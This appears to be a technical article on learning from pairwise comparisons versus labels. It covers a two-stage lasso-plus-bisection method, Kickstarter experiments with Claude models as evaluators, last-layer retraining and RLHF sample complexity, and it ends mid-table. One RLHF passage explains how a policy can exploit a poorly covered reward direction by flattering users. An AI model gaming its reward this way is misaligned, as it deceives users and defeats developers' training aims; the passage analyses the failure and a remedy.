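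Reaching ε = 0.1 with labels alone would take 200,000 labels. At κ = 1, a method that starts with the 3,700 labels therefore breaks even if it uses about 196,000 comparisons. If the analyst trusts the logistic formula and fits it to answers collected near the truth, γ²s²/ε² comparisons are enough, so the evaluators' noise γ can be as high as 8.9 units. The search that repeats each question until the tally is clear needs many more comparisons. At γ = 1.6, the last question in each of the five searches takes about 28,000 answers, and the earlier questions bring the total to roughly 187,000. To break even with this search, the shop would therefore need evaluators who judge predicted sales with noise of 1.6 units, while the sales records contain noise of 20.

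### What the simulations found

Cao and Bayati test the condition in simulations with 100 features, of which ten matter. They draw the ten coefficients from a uniform distribution and add normally distributed noise with σ equal to 1, 2 or 5 to the labels. The simulated evaluator has γ = 1 and perceives a difference in utility of exactly r^κ between the two candidates, where r is the remaining error in the coefficient. The goal of the search is to get each coefficient within 0.1 of its true value.

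Stage one uses a number of labels proportional to σ² log d, and cross-validation sets the lasso penalty. To compare the two-stage method with labels alone, Cao and Bayati count all the answers it used and train a separate lasso on the same number of labels. They divide the two-stage method's error by the lasso's and report the median ratio over 30 repetitions of each setting. The median is close to zero at κ = 0 and σ = 1. It rises with κ and eventually passes 1, after which labels alone give the lower error.

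To compare these results with the formula, one has to convert the precision. An error of 0.1 in each of ten coefficients is an error of 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, in the whole model. With that ε, the bare condition becomes κ < 0.5 + log₁₀ σ. The bare condition also takes c to be 1, but in these simulations the evaluator's edge is only about r^κ/2, so c is 0.5. The last column corrects for this:

| Label noise σ | Two-stage method won below κ of about | Bare condition | Condition with c = 0.5 |
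|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.65 | no limit up to 1 | 0.9 |

The simulations support the claim that noisier labels favour comparisons, but the bare condition is much too optimistic about the threshold. Under that condition, comparisons should win at σ = 5 for every permitted κ, but in the simulations they lost when κ was above 0.65.

Including c explains most of the discrepancy. The exact agreement at σ = 1 is probably partly luck, because several omitted factors shift the result in opposite directions. The lasso wastes some labels because it shrinks every coefficient towards zero and selects some irrelevant features. The search also wastes comparisons, increasingly so as κ rises. With the stopping boundary described earlier and η = 0.5, a question 0.1 from the truth takes about 120 answers at κ = 0.2 and 1,260 at κ = 0.65, which are 11 and 16 times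 the 1/edge² in the formula. This increase can explain part of the remaining gap at σ = 2 and σ = 5, where the ratio of comparisons to labels needed is about 1.6 and 3 times what the corrected condition implies. Stage one adds to the gap at every σ but doesn't explain why it widens, because the labels needed for stage one and for the lasso both increase with σ².

Cao and Bayati also vary the evaluator and the number of directions, keeping σ at 2. When γ falls from 1.1 to 0.8, the crossing point rises from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The corrected condition predicts a rise from 0.46 to 0.60, so sharper evaluators helped slightly more than expected. When the number of relevant features grows from 10 to 20 and then 50, the crossing point moves to lower values of κ, consistent with the corrected condition's predictions of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. With 50 directions, even a small decline in the evaluators'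 accuracy near the truth makes labels the better choice.

These simulations assume an evaluator who follows the formula exactly, answers independently and judges coefficients directly. They test whether the break-even result holds despite the constants left out of the algebra, but they can't show whether comparisons from real people would be more useful than additional labels.

Another example in the same paper probably contains a mistake in its stated settings. To show that labels can give a price coefficient the wrong sign, Cao and Bayati report an estimate of 0.47 from 2,000 labels, when the true coefficient is −0.5. They give the features a standard deviation of 100 and the noise a standard deviation of 200. With those settings, the standard error would be only about 0.05, and the estimate would be about 20 standard errors from the true value. Wrong signs do occur with fewer or noisier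 labels, as in the shop's case.

### Estimating the threshold from a pilot

Cao and Bayati suggest estimating σ, κ and c from a small pilot, since they aren't known in advance. The analyst can estimate σ from the stage-one model's residuals (the differences between its predictions and the labels), using either the training labels or a small labelled validation set. The validation set is safer, because a model with many features fits part of the noise in its training labels, which makes the estimate of σ too small. About 50 fresh labels are enough to estimate σ to within roughly 10%, if the model is good and the noise is close to normal.

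To estimate κ and c, the analyst asks evaluators to compare candidates on cases whose right answers the analyst knows, then fits both parameters to their choices, as Cao and Bayati did for the dot-counting study. This estimate is much less reliable. In that study the standard deviation of κ was about 0.25, and with s = 10 and ε = 0.1, an error of that size changes the threshold for σ by a factor of 2.4.

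In principle the analyst could avoid estimating κ. Almost all the comparisons go to questions near the truth, where each coefficient is within about ε/√s of its true value, so only the edge at that distance matters. Comparisons are cheaper when this edge exceeds

(ε/σ) · √(p_C / p_L),

again before constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and equal prices, the evaluators need an edge of 10%, which means choosing correctly 55% of the time. A few hundred pilot answers can show roughly whether they do. To allow for the repeated questions in the search, the analyst should ask for an edge three or four times as large.

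It is difficult to find cases where the analyst knows the truth precisely enough to test evaluators. A researcher who draws the dots knows how many there are, but the shop has only noisy records from which to estimate a product's true expected sales. With ε = 0.1 and five features, the shop would have to test evaluators at a distance of 0.045 units. Reaching that accuracy would require averaging about 200,000 sales records, as many labels as the whole problem would need without any comparisons.

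The shop therefore has to measure accuracy at larger distances and extrapolate using κ. If the pilot measures evaluators' accuracy 3 units from the truth, the distance that matters is 67 times smaller. An error of 0.25 in κ then changes the predicted edge by a factor of 2.9 and the predicted number of comparisons by a factor of 8.

A cheaper check is to correct one direction first and count the answers each question takes as the search interval narrows. Each time the distance to the truth halves, the count should grow by a factor of about 4^κ, so it roughly doubles at κ = 0.5 and quadruples at κ = 1. Single questions vary too much to show this growth, but the trend over several halvings can. If the count keeps quadrupling, more precision costs as much with comparisons as with labels, and the analyst can go back to whichever has been cheaper so far.

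## Experiments that spend part of a label budget on targeted feedback

Cao and Bayati also test the two-stage method on real data, which was not constructed so that only ten features affect the outcome. They predict how much money campaigns raise on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where creators receive their backers' pledges only if the total reaches a stated goal by a deadline.

### Predicting Kickstarter campaigns

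The data consist of 71,023 campaigns launched between January 2024 and April 2026, and a label is the recorded outcome of one campaign. The model predicts the logarithm of the ratio of pledges to goal from 9,828 features known at launch. About 7,000 features record words in the title and short description. The rest include the goal, the category, the country and market prices on the launch date. Cao and Bayati hold back 14,205 campaigns for testing and use the other 56,818 for training.

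Both methods get a budget of N queries. The labels-only method uses all of them for labels and fits a lasso. The two-stage method uses 90% for labels and 10% for comparisons. It first fits a lasso to its labels, and this lasso selects on average 30 features at N = 100 and 67 at N = 500. It then uses the comparisons to adjust the model within those features, one direction at a time. In each comparison, the evaluator sees two sets of predictions for the same eight campaigns and picks the set that seems more accurate.

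The evaluator in the main experiment is a program that uses a lasso, trained on all 56,818 training campaigns, to make its own prediction for every campaign. It chooses the set with the smaller mean squared distance from those predictions, but makes random errors according to the logistic formula, with γ set to 0.01 or 0.25.

Cao and Bayati measure accuracy on the test campaigns by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average outcome for every campaign scores 0. The table gives their means over 30 repetitions for the sharper evaluator (γ = 0.01), followed by an estimate of how many labels each comparison replaced:

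| Budget N | R², labels only | R², labels and comparisons | Labels replaced by one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 | 6 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.2 |

At N = 100, for example, the two-stage method uses 90 labels and ten comparisons, and it does as well as a lasso with 150 labels. The ten comparisons therefore replace 60 labels, or six each. The other estimates come from the same calculation, with linear interpolation between the budgets tested.

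The gain is 0.071 at N = 100 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.094) and still about 0.03 at N = 150. From N = 200 on, the intervals include zero, so the small deficits at N = 300 and N = 500 could be due to chance.

The largest gain is over a lasso that, on average, was no more useful than predicting the mean of the 100 labels for every campaign. The lasso's R² was −0.009, and predicting the mean would give an expected R² of about −0.01. By N = 250, the lasso explains 15% of the variation and the comparisons no longer give an advantage.

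### Why the advantage disappears

Cao and Bayati present this crossover as an example of the LNCA condition, since comparisons are most useful when labels are scarce and noisy. But the condition does not include the number of labels the analyst already has, and each label is as noisy at N = 500 as at N = 100. In the theory, comparisons become more useful relative to labels as the required precision rises, or stay equally useful relative to them at κ = 1, but on Kickstarter they became less useful relative to labels as the model became more precise.

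The simulated evaluator is a case where comparisons should keep pace. Suppose a step of size t along the chosen direction changes the prediction for campaign i by aᵢt, and t* is the step that brings the eight predictions closest to the evaluator's own. For candidates at t − Δ/2 and t + Δ/2, the difference in mean squared error is

2ΔA · |t − t*|,

where A is the average of aᵢ² over the eight campaigns. The difference shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, so κ = 1. With a fixed and correct list of features, a comparison should then replace roughly the same number of labels at every level of precision. Instead, the number fell from six to about 0.2.

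One likely reason is that the list of features is neither fixed nor correct. If everything that the evaluator's own lasso fails to explain counts as noise, then by the rule of thumb for the lasso, 90 labels are enough to reliably find one of the 9,828 features only if it accounts for at least about 44% of the variation by itself. With 450 labels, the threshold is about 9%. Much of the benefit of extra labels in this range may therefore come from finding new features, which comparisons can't do.

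The number of comparisons also matters. Ten yes-or-no answers are too few to refine 30 coefficients, but they can correct one or two large errors, which a model fitted to 90 labels probably has. At N = 500, there are 50 comparisons for 67 coefficients, and fitting to the labels has already removed the largest errors.

Even at N = 500, the simulated evaluator's comparisons did not damage the model. By interpolation between budgets, a lasso trained on 450 labels would score about 0.231. Adding the 50 comparisons gave a score of 0.234, while adding 50 more labels instead would have given 0.249.

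The formula also explains why the evaluator's noise hardly mattered. With γ = 0.25 instead of 0.01, the score at N = 100 was 0.060 instead of 0.062. For each comparison, Cao and Bayati draw 200 unlabelled campaigns at random and show the evaluator the eight whose features lie furthest along the chosen direction, which makes A large. Doubling every aᵢ quadruples the difference in error, which helps the evaluator as much as cutting γ to a quarter. An analyst can therefore partly compensate for a noisy evaluator by asking about cases where the two candidates disagree strongly.

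### The same number of comparisons, used differently

To see whether any method would benefit from these comparisons, Cao and Bayati also run a simplified version of direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the same lasso fit and uses the same selected features, evaluator and number of comparisons. But it collects all its comparisons around the starting model, without adapting them to earlier answers. It then fits all the selected coefficients at once by logistic regression, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model's predictions.

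This DPO-style fit scored lower than labels alone at every budget. With the sharper evaluator, it scored −0.019 at N = 100, 0.130 at N = 250 and 0.218 at N = 500. Cao and Bayati explain that untargeted comparisons fall largely along directions in which the starting model is already accurate, so fitting them mostly adds noise.

They also ran the same logistic regression on the pairs that the two-stage method had chosen, which helps to separate the effect of choosing better questions from the effect of how the answers are used. It scored 0.042 at N = 100 and 0.071 at N = 150, above labels alone both times. At N = 100, the two-stage method beat the DPO-style fit by 0.081, of which 0.061 therefore came from better questions and 0.020 from how it used the answers.

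The targeted pairs did not always help. At N = 250, they lowered the DPO-style score from 0.130 to 0.067. Bisection asks about one direction at a time, which Cao and Bayati point out suits a step-by-step search but leaves a regression on all the coefficients poorly determined. An analyst who plans to fit all the coefficients at once needs questions that cover all the directions.

DPO might also have done better with more tuning. Cao and Bayati used one fixed penalty strength and report that changing it doesn't qualitatively change the results. But a penalty strong enough to cancel the effect of the comparisons would have left the model at N = 500 with its 450-label score of about 0.231, which is better than 0.218. The experiment is also far from DPO's usual setting, since it fits a few dozen coefficients to at most 50 comparisons.

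### What the budget leaves out

The budget counts a comparison as one query, although each one covers eight campaigns. The ten comparisons at N = 100 contain 80 judgments, so each judgment replaced only 0.75 labels. If each judgment counts as one label, the two-stage method used the equivalent of 170 labels, and a lasso with 170 labels would score about 0.080 instead of 0.062. By this count, labels alone give a better score than the two-stage method at every budget in the table.

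Cao and Bayati call their accounting conservative because a comparison is usually cheaper than a label. This is less clear when workers must compare two sets of eight predictions. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, workers took about as long to compare even two single items as to score one.

Some of the benefit of using eight campaigns is greater reliability. If an evaluator is right about each campaign 60% of the time and errs independently, a majority of eight votes, with ties broken at random, is right 71% of the time. In the theory, an analyst can get this extra reliability only by repeating comparisons.

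The budget also excludes the 56,818 labels used to train the simulated evaluator, more than a hundred times the largest budget. The evaluator's predictions have an R² of 0.459, and anyone who had such a program would use those predictions directly instead of asking it ten questions. It is meant to represent a human expert, but nobody has measured whether crowdfunding experts predict this well. It also suits the method unusually well because its predictions are a linear function of the same 9,828 features that the model uses, whereas a person's opinions would be harder for the model to match.

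### Language models as evaluators

To test a more realistic source of knowledge, Cao and Bayati replace the simulated evaluator with three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each prompt lists the name, short description, category, country, goal and launch date of eight campaigns, with two predicted funding ratios for each. It also includes a few of the labelled campaigns as examples. The language model chooses one prediction per campaign, and the majority of its eight choices counts as the answer. Cao and Bayati also widen the gap between the two predicted ratios to a factor of 2.5 to 4.

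The table shows how much each language model's comparisons raised or lowered the mean R² over ten repetitions, compared with spending the whole budget on labels:

| Budget N | R², labels only | Change with Haiku | Change with Sonnet | Change with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.019 | +0.063 | +0.086 | +0.084 |
| 150 | 0.038 | +0.046 | +0.064 | +0.054 |
| 200 | 0.102 | +0.006 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
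| 250 | 0.136 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.007 |
| 300 | 0.176 | −0.025 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| 500 | 0.249 | −0.141 | −0.037 | −0.057 |

At N = 100, feedback from each model did better than labels alone in nine of the ten repetitions. R² was 0.067 with Sonnet and 0.065 with Opus, about as high as with the simulated evaluator, so the gain at small budgets doesn't require an evaluator trained on 56,818 labels.

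It doesn't require very accurate choices either. Haiku's choices matched the campaigns' actual outcomes 52 to 60% of the time, Sonnet's 61 to 69% and Opus's 64 to 70%. Even the best possible forecaster would score below 100%, because luck affects how much a campaign raises. The prompts include campaign names, so the models could have used memorized outcomes for some campaigns, but accuracies this low suggest that they rarely did.

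At N = 500, the language models made the predictions worse. A lasso with 450 labels would score about 0.231, and adding Haiku's 50 comparisons lowered this to 0.109. Haiku's accuracy fell from 0.59 at N = 100 to 0.52 at N = 300 and above. Cao and Bayati attribute this decline, which κ describes, to the better starting model, because both candidates are then closer to the truth and harder to tell apart.

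At Haiku's 52% accuracy, it would take more than 600 answers to settle one question reliably, but the version of bisection used here updates after every answer. If it had repeated each question until one answer was clearly ahead, it would have used up the 50 comparisons before Haiku's errors could do much damage.

Sonnet and Opus also lowered the score, to 0.212 and 0.192, but their accuracy never fell below 61%, so random errors are a less convincing explanation for their results. They may share a consistent bias, such as overrating certain kinds of project. Feedback from a biased evaluator can help a model that has learned almost nothing but hurt it once it is more accurate than the evaluator.

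A call to a language model costs little, so it matters less that each comparison contains eight judgments. But at that price, Claude could also predict funding ratios directly for all 4,000 unlabelled campaigns from which the comparisons are drawn, and the analyst could train the lasso on those predictions together with the real labels. Without this baseline, the experiment can't show whether comparisons are the best way to use the information in a language model.

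### Retraining only the last layer

The Kickstarter experiments simultaneously change the kind of question, the cases people are asked about, and the directions in which the model is corrected. Earlier work on classifiers restricts correction to a subspace but still uses labels, which makes it easier to see how much a good subspace helps.

The last layer of a neural network reaches a decision by computing a weighted sum of features from earlier layers, such as signs of feathers or water. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson correct a network by changing only these weights. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the background. Its average accuracy was 98.1% when each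 of the four combinations of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst combination was only 74.9%.

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the flawed data.
2. Collect a much smaller set of labelled images in which all four combinations are equally common, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
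3. Freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer to the balanced set by logistic regression, with a lasso penalty that drops irrelevant features.

Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell to 94.2%. On three other benchmarks, the worst group's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour in celebrity photographs, from 65.9% to 74.7% for the logical relation between two sentences, and from 55.6% to 70.1% for toxic comments.

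The method works because the network had learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds from the flawed labels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images where the background always matched the bird. It was right only 38.4% of the time in the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network's features already contained the information about the birds, but the last layer gave it too little weight. As with the lasso's list of features, noisy or misleading labels can be enough to find a useful subspace even when the model trained on them is wrong.

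This subspace is small only compared with the whole network. The image classifier passes 2,048 features to its last layer and has more than 20 million parameters. The lasso penalty reduces the number of features in use without requiring anyone to know beforehand which few will matter.

Retraining only a model's last layer is not enough for some corrections. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with the texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but training the entire network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The features evidently did not represent shape well enough for retraining the last layer alone to achieve the same result.

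### How much of the gain comes from the examples

Retraining the last layer on new labels from a balanced set changes both the directions being corrected and the mix of examples. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of these two changes. They vary the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, both in the data used to train the whole network and in the held-out data used to retrain the last layer. For a fair baseline, they add the held-out data to an ordinary network's training set.

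Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training data, and little or no improvement when the balance was equal. A retrained last layer also scored about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same balance. The measurements did not support Hill and colleagues' initial suspicion that the two-stage procedure itself favours less biased classifiers.

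Restricting the correction to a subspace therefore meant that only a small set of examples had to be balanced, but it did not make the classifier more accurate than training the whole network on equally balanced data. Similarly, much of the gain from targeted comparisons on Kickstarter at N = 100 came from the choice of questions.

Balanced examples can be scarce and require extra labeling. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and its smallest group has 56. A balanced set drawn from it can contain at most 224 images, 56 from each of the four groups, and someone has to record the background of every image as well as the bird. If the dataset were a tenth of that size, the balanced set would have only five or six images per group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the balanced set may contain very few samples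 when data are limited and the misleading correlation is strong.

The analyst also has to know which feature is misleading before balancing the data against it. In Waterbirds that feature is obviously the background, but in a medical archive it may be a mark that nobody has noticed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

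### Learning the directions before collecting the new labels

*Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the two-stage method because it first reduces the number of directions. It uses plentiful labels from a source dataset to find perpendicular directions in a pretrained network's features, each of which must help predict the source labels. The analyst then collects a few labels from the target dataset, where the model will be used, and fits a linear classifier to those examples' positions along the chosen directions.

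Using fewer directions reduces the error from having too few labels, but can increase the error from leaving out useful directions. Ten labels are far too few to determine a classifier with 2,048 free weights. They constrain a classifier with three weights much more, but it fails if none of its three directions is useful in the new setting. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a diverse set of directions, so that at least some remain useful when conditions change. In their theoretical analysis, they find that the projection can reduce the number of target labels needed by better balancing these errors.

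*Project and Probe* uses labels in its second stage, so it can save target labels without any advantage from comparisons. The two-stage method needs to beat this kind of baseline, and the Kickstarter data would allow a direct test. An analyst could take the features selected from the first 90 labels and choose campaigns by the same rule that selects them for comparisons. The analyst would then look up the campaigns' recorded outcomes instead of asking an evaluator about them, and refit only the selected coefficients. Using ten outcomes would match the number of queries, and using 80 would match the number of judgments. If the targeted labels did as well as the comparisons, the saving would come from the directions and the choice of campaigns. Any remaining advantage for the comparisons would probably come from the evaluator's knowledge.

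## How far the argument carries over to reinforcement learning from human feedback

On Kickstarter, the model that learned from comparisons was itself the product, and its users wanted accurate predictions. In RLHF, comparisons usually come in large batches, and developers use the reward model only as a means of training a good policy for a language model or a robot.

The natural measure of failure is the policy's shortfall, the average difference in true reward between the best response to a prompt and the response the policy gives. A reward model can have large errors without causing any shortfall, for example if it overrates every response to a prompt by ten points. But a reward model that is right about 99 responses out of 100 can cause a large shortfall, because a policy trained on it will tend to produce the one bad response it overrates.

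### How many comparisons a linear reward model needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simple version of RLHF. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into d fixed features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. People compare pairs of responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers choose the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. With probability 1 − δ, the typical error in the predicted reward gaps, measured over the pairs that people compared, is at most a constant times

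√((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows as d/ε², as the number of labels does in ordinary regression. The constant depends heavily on how large the rewards can be, because a comparison with an obvious winner gives little information about how much better the winner is. Raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 870.

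Choosing better questions can't improve the dependence on ε as long as the Bradley–Terry formula holds. If people prefer the better response with probability p, one answer gives p(1 − p) units of Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a number, about the reward gap. This is at most 1/4. If the features of two responses differ by a vector of length at most L, n answers give at most nL²/4 units about all the weights combined. If this information is spread evenly over d weights, the total squared error is about 4d²/(nL²). Restricting the model to s directions replaces d² with s², the same saving that Cao and Bayati's formula gives at κ = 1. But the error still shrinks only as 1/√n, however the analyst chooses the questions.

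If only s of the d features matter, developers can use fewer comparisons, even without knowing which features those are. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that the best achievable squared error with n comparisons then scales as s log(d/s)/n instead of d/n. Their method that reaches this rate tries every possible set of s features, which is impractical. A lasso version achieves a nearby rate, (s log d)/n, if the features are not too strongly correlated in the compared pairs. Without that condition, they prove only the slower rate √((s log d)/n) for the lasso.

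Yao and colleagues tested the lasso version on human preferences between language-model responses. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 2,048 features in its last layer, and trained only the weights on those features. The lasso penalty raised accuracy on held-out pairs by at least 3%. It kept about 92 features with 800 comparisons and about 154 with 3,200. With s as the number of features kept and d as 2,048, s log d is about 700 and 1,170, so the theory predicts that the lasso reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a factor of three. The number of features kept was still growing as comparisons were added, so the experiment doesn't show how many features matter.

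When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network with a penalty on the last layer, the gain was only 0.9%. Even that may be slightly too high, because it is the peak of a curve fitted to the test results for many penalty strengths. Nobody selected the questions in any of these experiments, so the gains come entirely from restricting the model. These are gains in predicting preferences, and Yao and colleagues leave the quality of the resulting policies to future work.

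### When only the best response matters

Estimating how much better one response is than another to within ε takes a number of answers proportional to 1/ε², but learning which one is better can take far fewer. Suppose one response is better by 1 unit, so people prefer it 73% of the time. The majority of 25 independent answers picks the wrong response 0.7% of the time, and the majority of 51 does so 0.02% of the time. Estimating the size of the gap takes about 500 answers for a standard error of 0.1 and about 50,000 for a standard error of 0.01.

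Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a general result of this kind for comparisons collected in one batch from the starting model. If the system always gives the response that the reward model ranks highest, its expected shortfall falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Earlier guarantees for recovering the whole randomised policy, including the probability of every response, require on the order of 1/ε.

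The result assumes that the class of reward models includes the true one and that, for every prompt, the best response beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. Language models can produce many nearly identical responses, so the margin may be tiny. In the example with two responses, shrinking the margin from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of answers needed by about 100.

However, the two-stage method is less useful for RLHF when the margin is large. It saves the most when users need high precision, and choosing the best response requires only enough precision to determine the ranking.

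### Directions that the comparisons must cover

The error bound for linear reward models limits the average error over pairs like those that people compared. It gives no guarantee for responses that differ in other ways.

Suppose the compared responses typically differ by 1 unit in accuracy but by only 0.01 units in flattery. Almost any weight on flattery then fits the recorded answers. Its error will be about 100 times as large as that of the weight on accuracy, and estimating it as precisely would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. But the policy can vary flattery much more than the compared responses did, so if the weight is too high, it can easily raise its score by flattering.

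A larger batch may not reduce the shortfall. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy that picks the highest-scoring response has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every batch size n above 1. In a simpler example, a flattering response is 1 unit worse than the ordinary one and appears in only one comparison, however large the batch. People will prefer it in that comparison 27% of the time. If they do, the fit gives it the highest score allowed, because no other comparison contradicts that one, and the policy always picks it. The expected shortfall is therefore about 0.27 for a batch of any size.

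Their remedy is *pessimism*, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. In simplified form, the policy maximises

θ̂·(φ − v) − c √(d/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ − v)‖,

where θ̂ is the vector of fitted weights, φ contains a response's features, v contains those of a typical response, and c is a constant. The matrix Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction. The allowance is large for a response that differs from the typical one in a direction that the comparisons barely covered, such as flattery.

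Pessimism reduces what the comparisons need to cover, from every direction in which the reward model might overrate something to only those in which the best policy differs from typical responses. Zhu and colleagues note that the exact method may not be practical for neural networks. They add that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

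### Choosing comparisons to improve coverage

Developers can also improve coverage by choosing what people compare. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that chooses all the comparisons before collecting any human feedback. The algorithm first learns how an environment, such as a robot's surroundings, responds to actions. It then repeatedly looks for two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. Once it has enough pairs, it runs each policy, records what happens, and sends all the recordings to human evaluators together.

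The number of human answers this method needs depends on the number of reward features and the size of the rewards, but not on the number of states or actions in the environment. Suppose there are 1,000 states, ten actions and ten features, and the total reward is at most 1. Ignoring constants and a shared factor of 1/ε², the upper bound is about 100 million answers for an earlier method and about 9,000 for this one. The reduction comes from no longer asking people about things the system can learn by itself, and it doesn't require adapting to their answers. The same recordings can also be used to learn several reward functions.

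A simpler way to improve coverage is to keep drawing responses from the current model. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while *on-policy* DPO alternates between collecting a batch of comparisons of the current model's responses and updating the model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of good response once in 1,000 attempts. About 0.2% of random pairs will include one. If a first batch of comparisons raises the model's rate to 10%, then 19% of the pairs in the next batch will include one, and the next update will be more accurate.

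They measure coverage by a number C, which is large when the starting model's responses vary little in directions along which the target model's responses vary a lot. Let R limit the distance between the two models' parameters. To bring the learned parameters within ε of the target, a method that samples only from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). For C = 10,000 and R = 5, these formulas give the following figures, without constants and further logarithms:

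| Precision ε | Comparisons from the starting model only | On-policy comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

This is better evidence of a saving than a comparison between two upper bounds, because the figure for the starting model is a worst-case minimum for any method that samples only from that model. The on-policy figure also grows as 1/ε² once ε is small, consistent with the limit on Fisher information. The saving is that poor coverage no longer multiplies the amount of data needed for a given precision.

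On-policy sampling still needs a first batch of at least about C comparisons. The theory also assumes that the model should learn the annotator's preferences, and Kim and colleagues point out that the model will converge to those preferences even if it should not. In their experiments on language-model alignment, on-policy DPO outperformed DPO on fixed data and kept improving over successive rounds.

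Another proposed design removes the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current model, and the other half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses chosen to keep the largest prediction error small. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons grows as dR²/ε². The developers can work out the fixed distribution before collecting any answers, but they must solve an optimisation problem for every possible prompt.

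All three approaches let every feature's weight change. They need less human feedback because of how they choose examples, whereas Yao and colleagues' experiments needed less because they restricted the model.

### PreferenceEKF: both savings in one method

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, combine the two. Their method, PreferenceEKF, learns a neural reward model for controlling simulated robots. It confines learning to a subspace and selects each question using the answers so far:

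1. **Warm start.** An annotator compares eight pairs of movement sequences, each 50 steps long. The reward model, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trains on these answers for 420 steps.
2. **Subspace.** The method discards the first 20 steps and saves the network's parameters at every second step after that, which gives 200 snapshots. A singular value decomposition turns these into 200 perpendicular directions. The model's parameters are then θ = θ₀ + Az, where θ₀ is the last snapshot, A contains the directions, and z contains 200 adjustable numbers.
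3. **Belief.** A normal distribution over z, centred at zero, represents what the method knows about the best correction.
4. **Question.** The method draws 100 reward models from this distribution and uses them to pick the most informative pair from a pool of 150,000.
5. **Update.** After each answer, an extended Kalman filter adjusts the mean and spread of the distribution. Steps 4 and 5 repeat 60 times.

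*Information gain* measures how informative a comparison is. It equals the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If every model gives each sequence a 50% chance of winning, the gain is zero, because all the models predict that the annotator will choose at random. If half the models give the first sequence a 95% chance and half give it 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the gain is 0.71 bits, because the annotator's answer will show which half is more likely to be right.

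The update is easiest to follow for a single number z. If the belief has variance P, the predicted probability is p̂, and y is 1 or 0 depending on the answer, the mean moves by

K(y − p̂), where K = PH / (H²P + V).

Here H is the change in the predicted probability per unit of z, and V allows for mistaken answers. Zhou and Biyik set both V and the initial P to 0.07. With H = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.5, K is 0.4, so an answer of 1 raises the mean by 0.2 and reduces the variance from 0.07 to 0.056.

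Suppose the model is confident, with p̂ = 0.95, and the annotator chooses the other sequence. H falls to 0.095, and the mean moves by only 0.09. An exact Bayesian update would move the mean about twice as far as in the first case. The approximation therefore limits the effect of careless answers, but it also makes the model slow to correct a confident mistake.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded movements that includes running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and navigation through mazes. The annotators in the main experiments were simulated. They preferred the sequence with the higher true reward, with 5 to 15% of answers wrong. The measure of success was how well each reward model predicted answers to 3,000 further questions, averaged over the 60 rounds and put on a common scale. There were four alternatives, and the table gives the benefit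 of selecting questions for each method as well as PreferenceEKF's lead when all of them selected questions:

| Method | Selected questions minus random questions | PreferenceEKF's lead |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | −0.02 | 0.25 |
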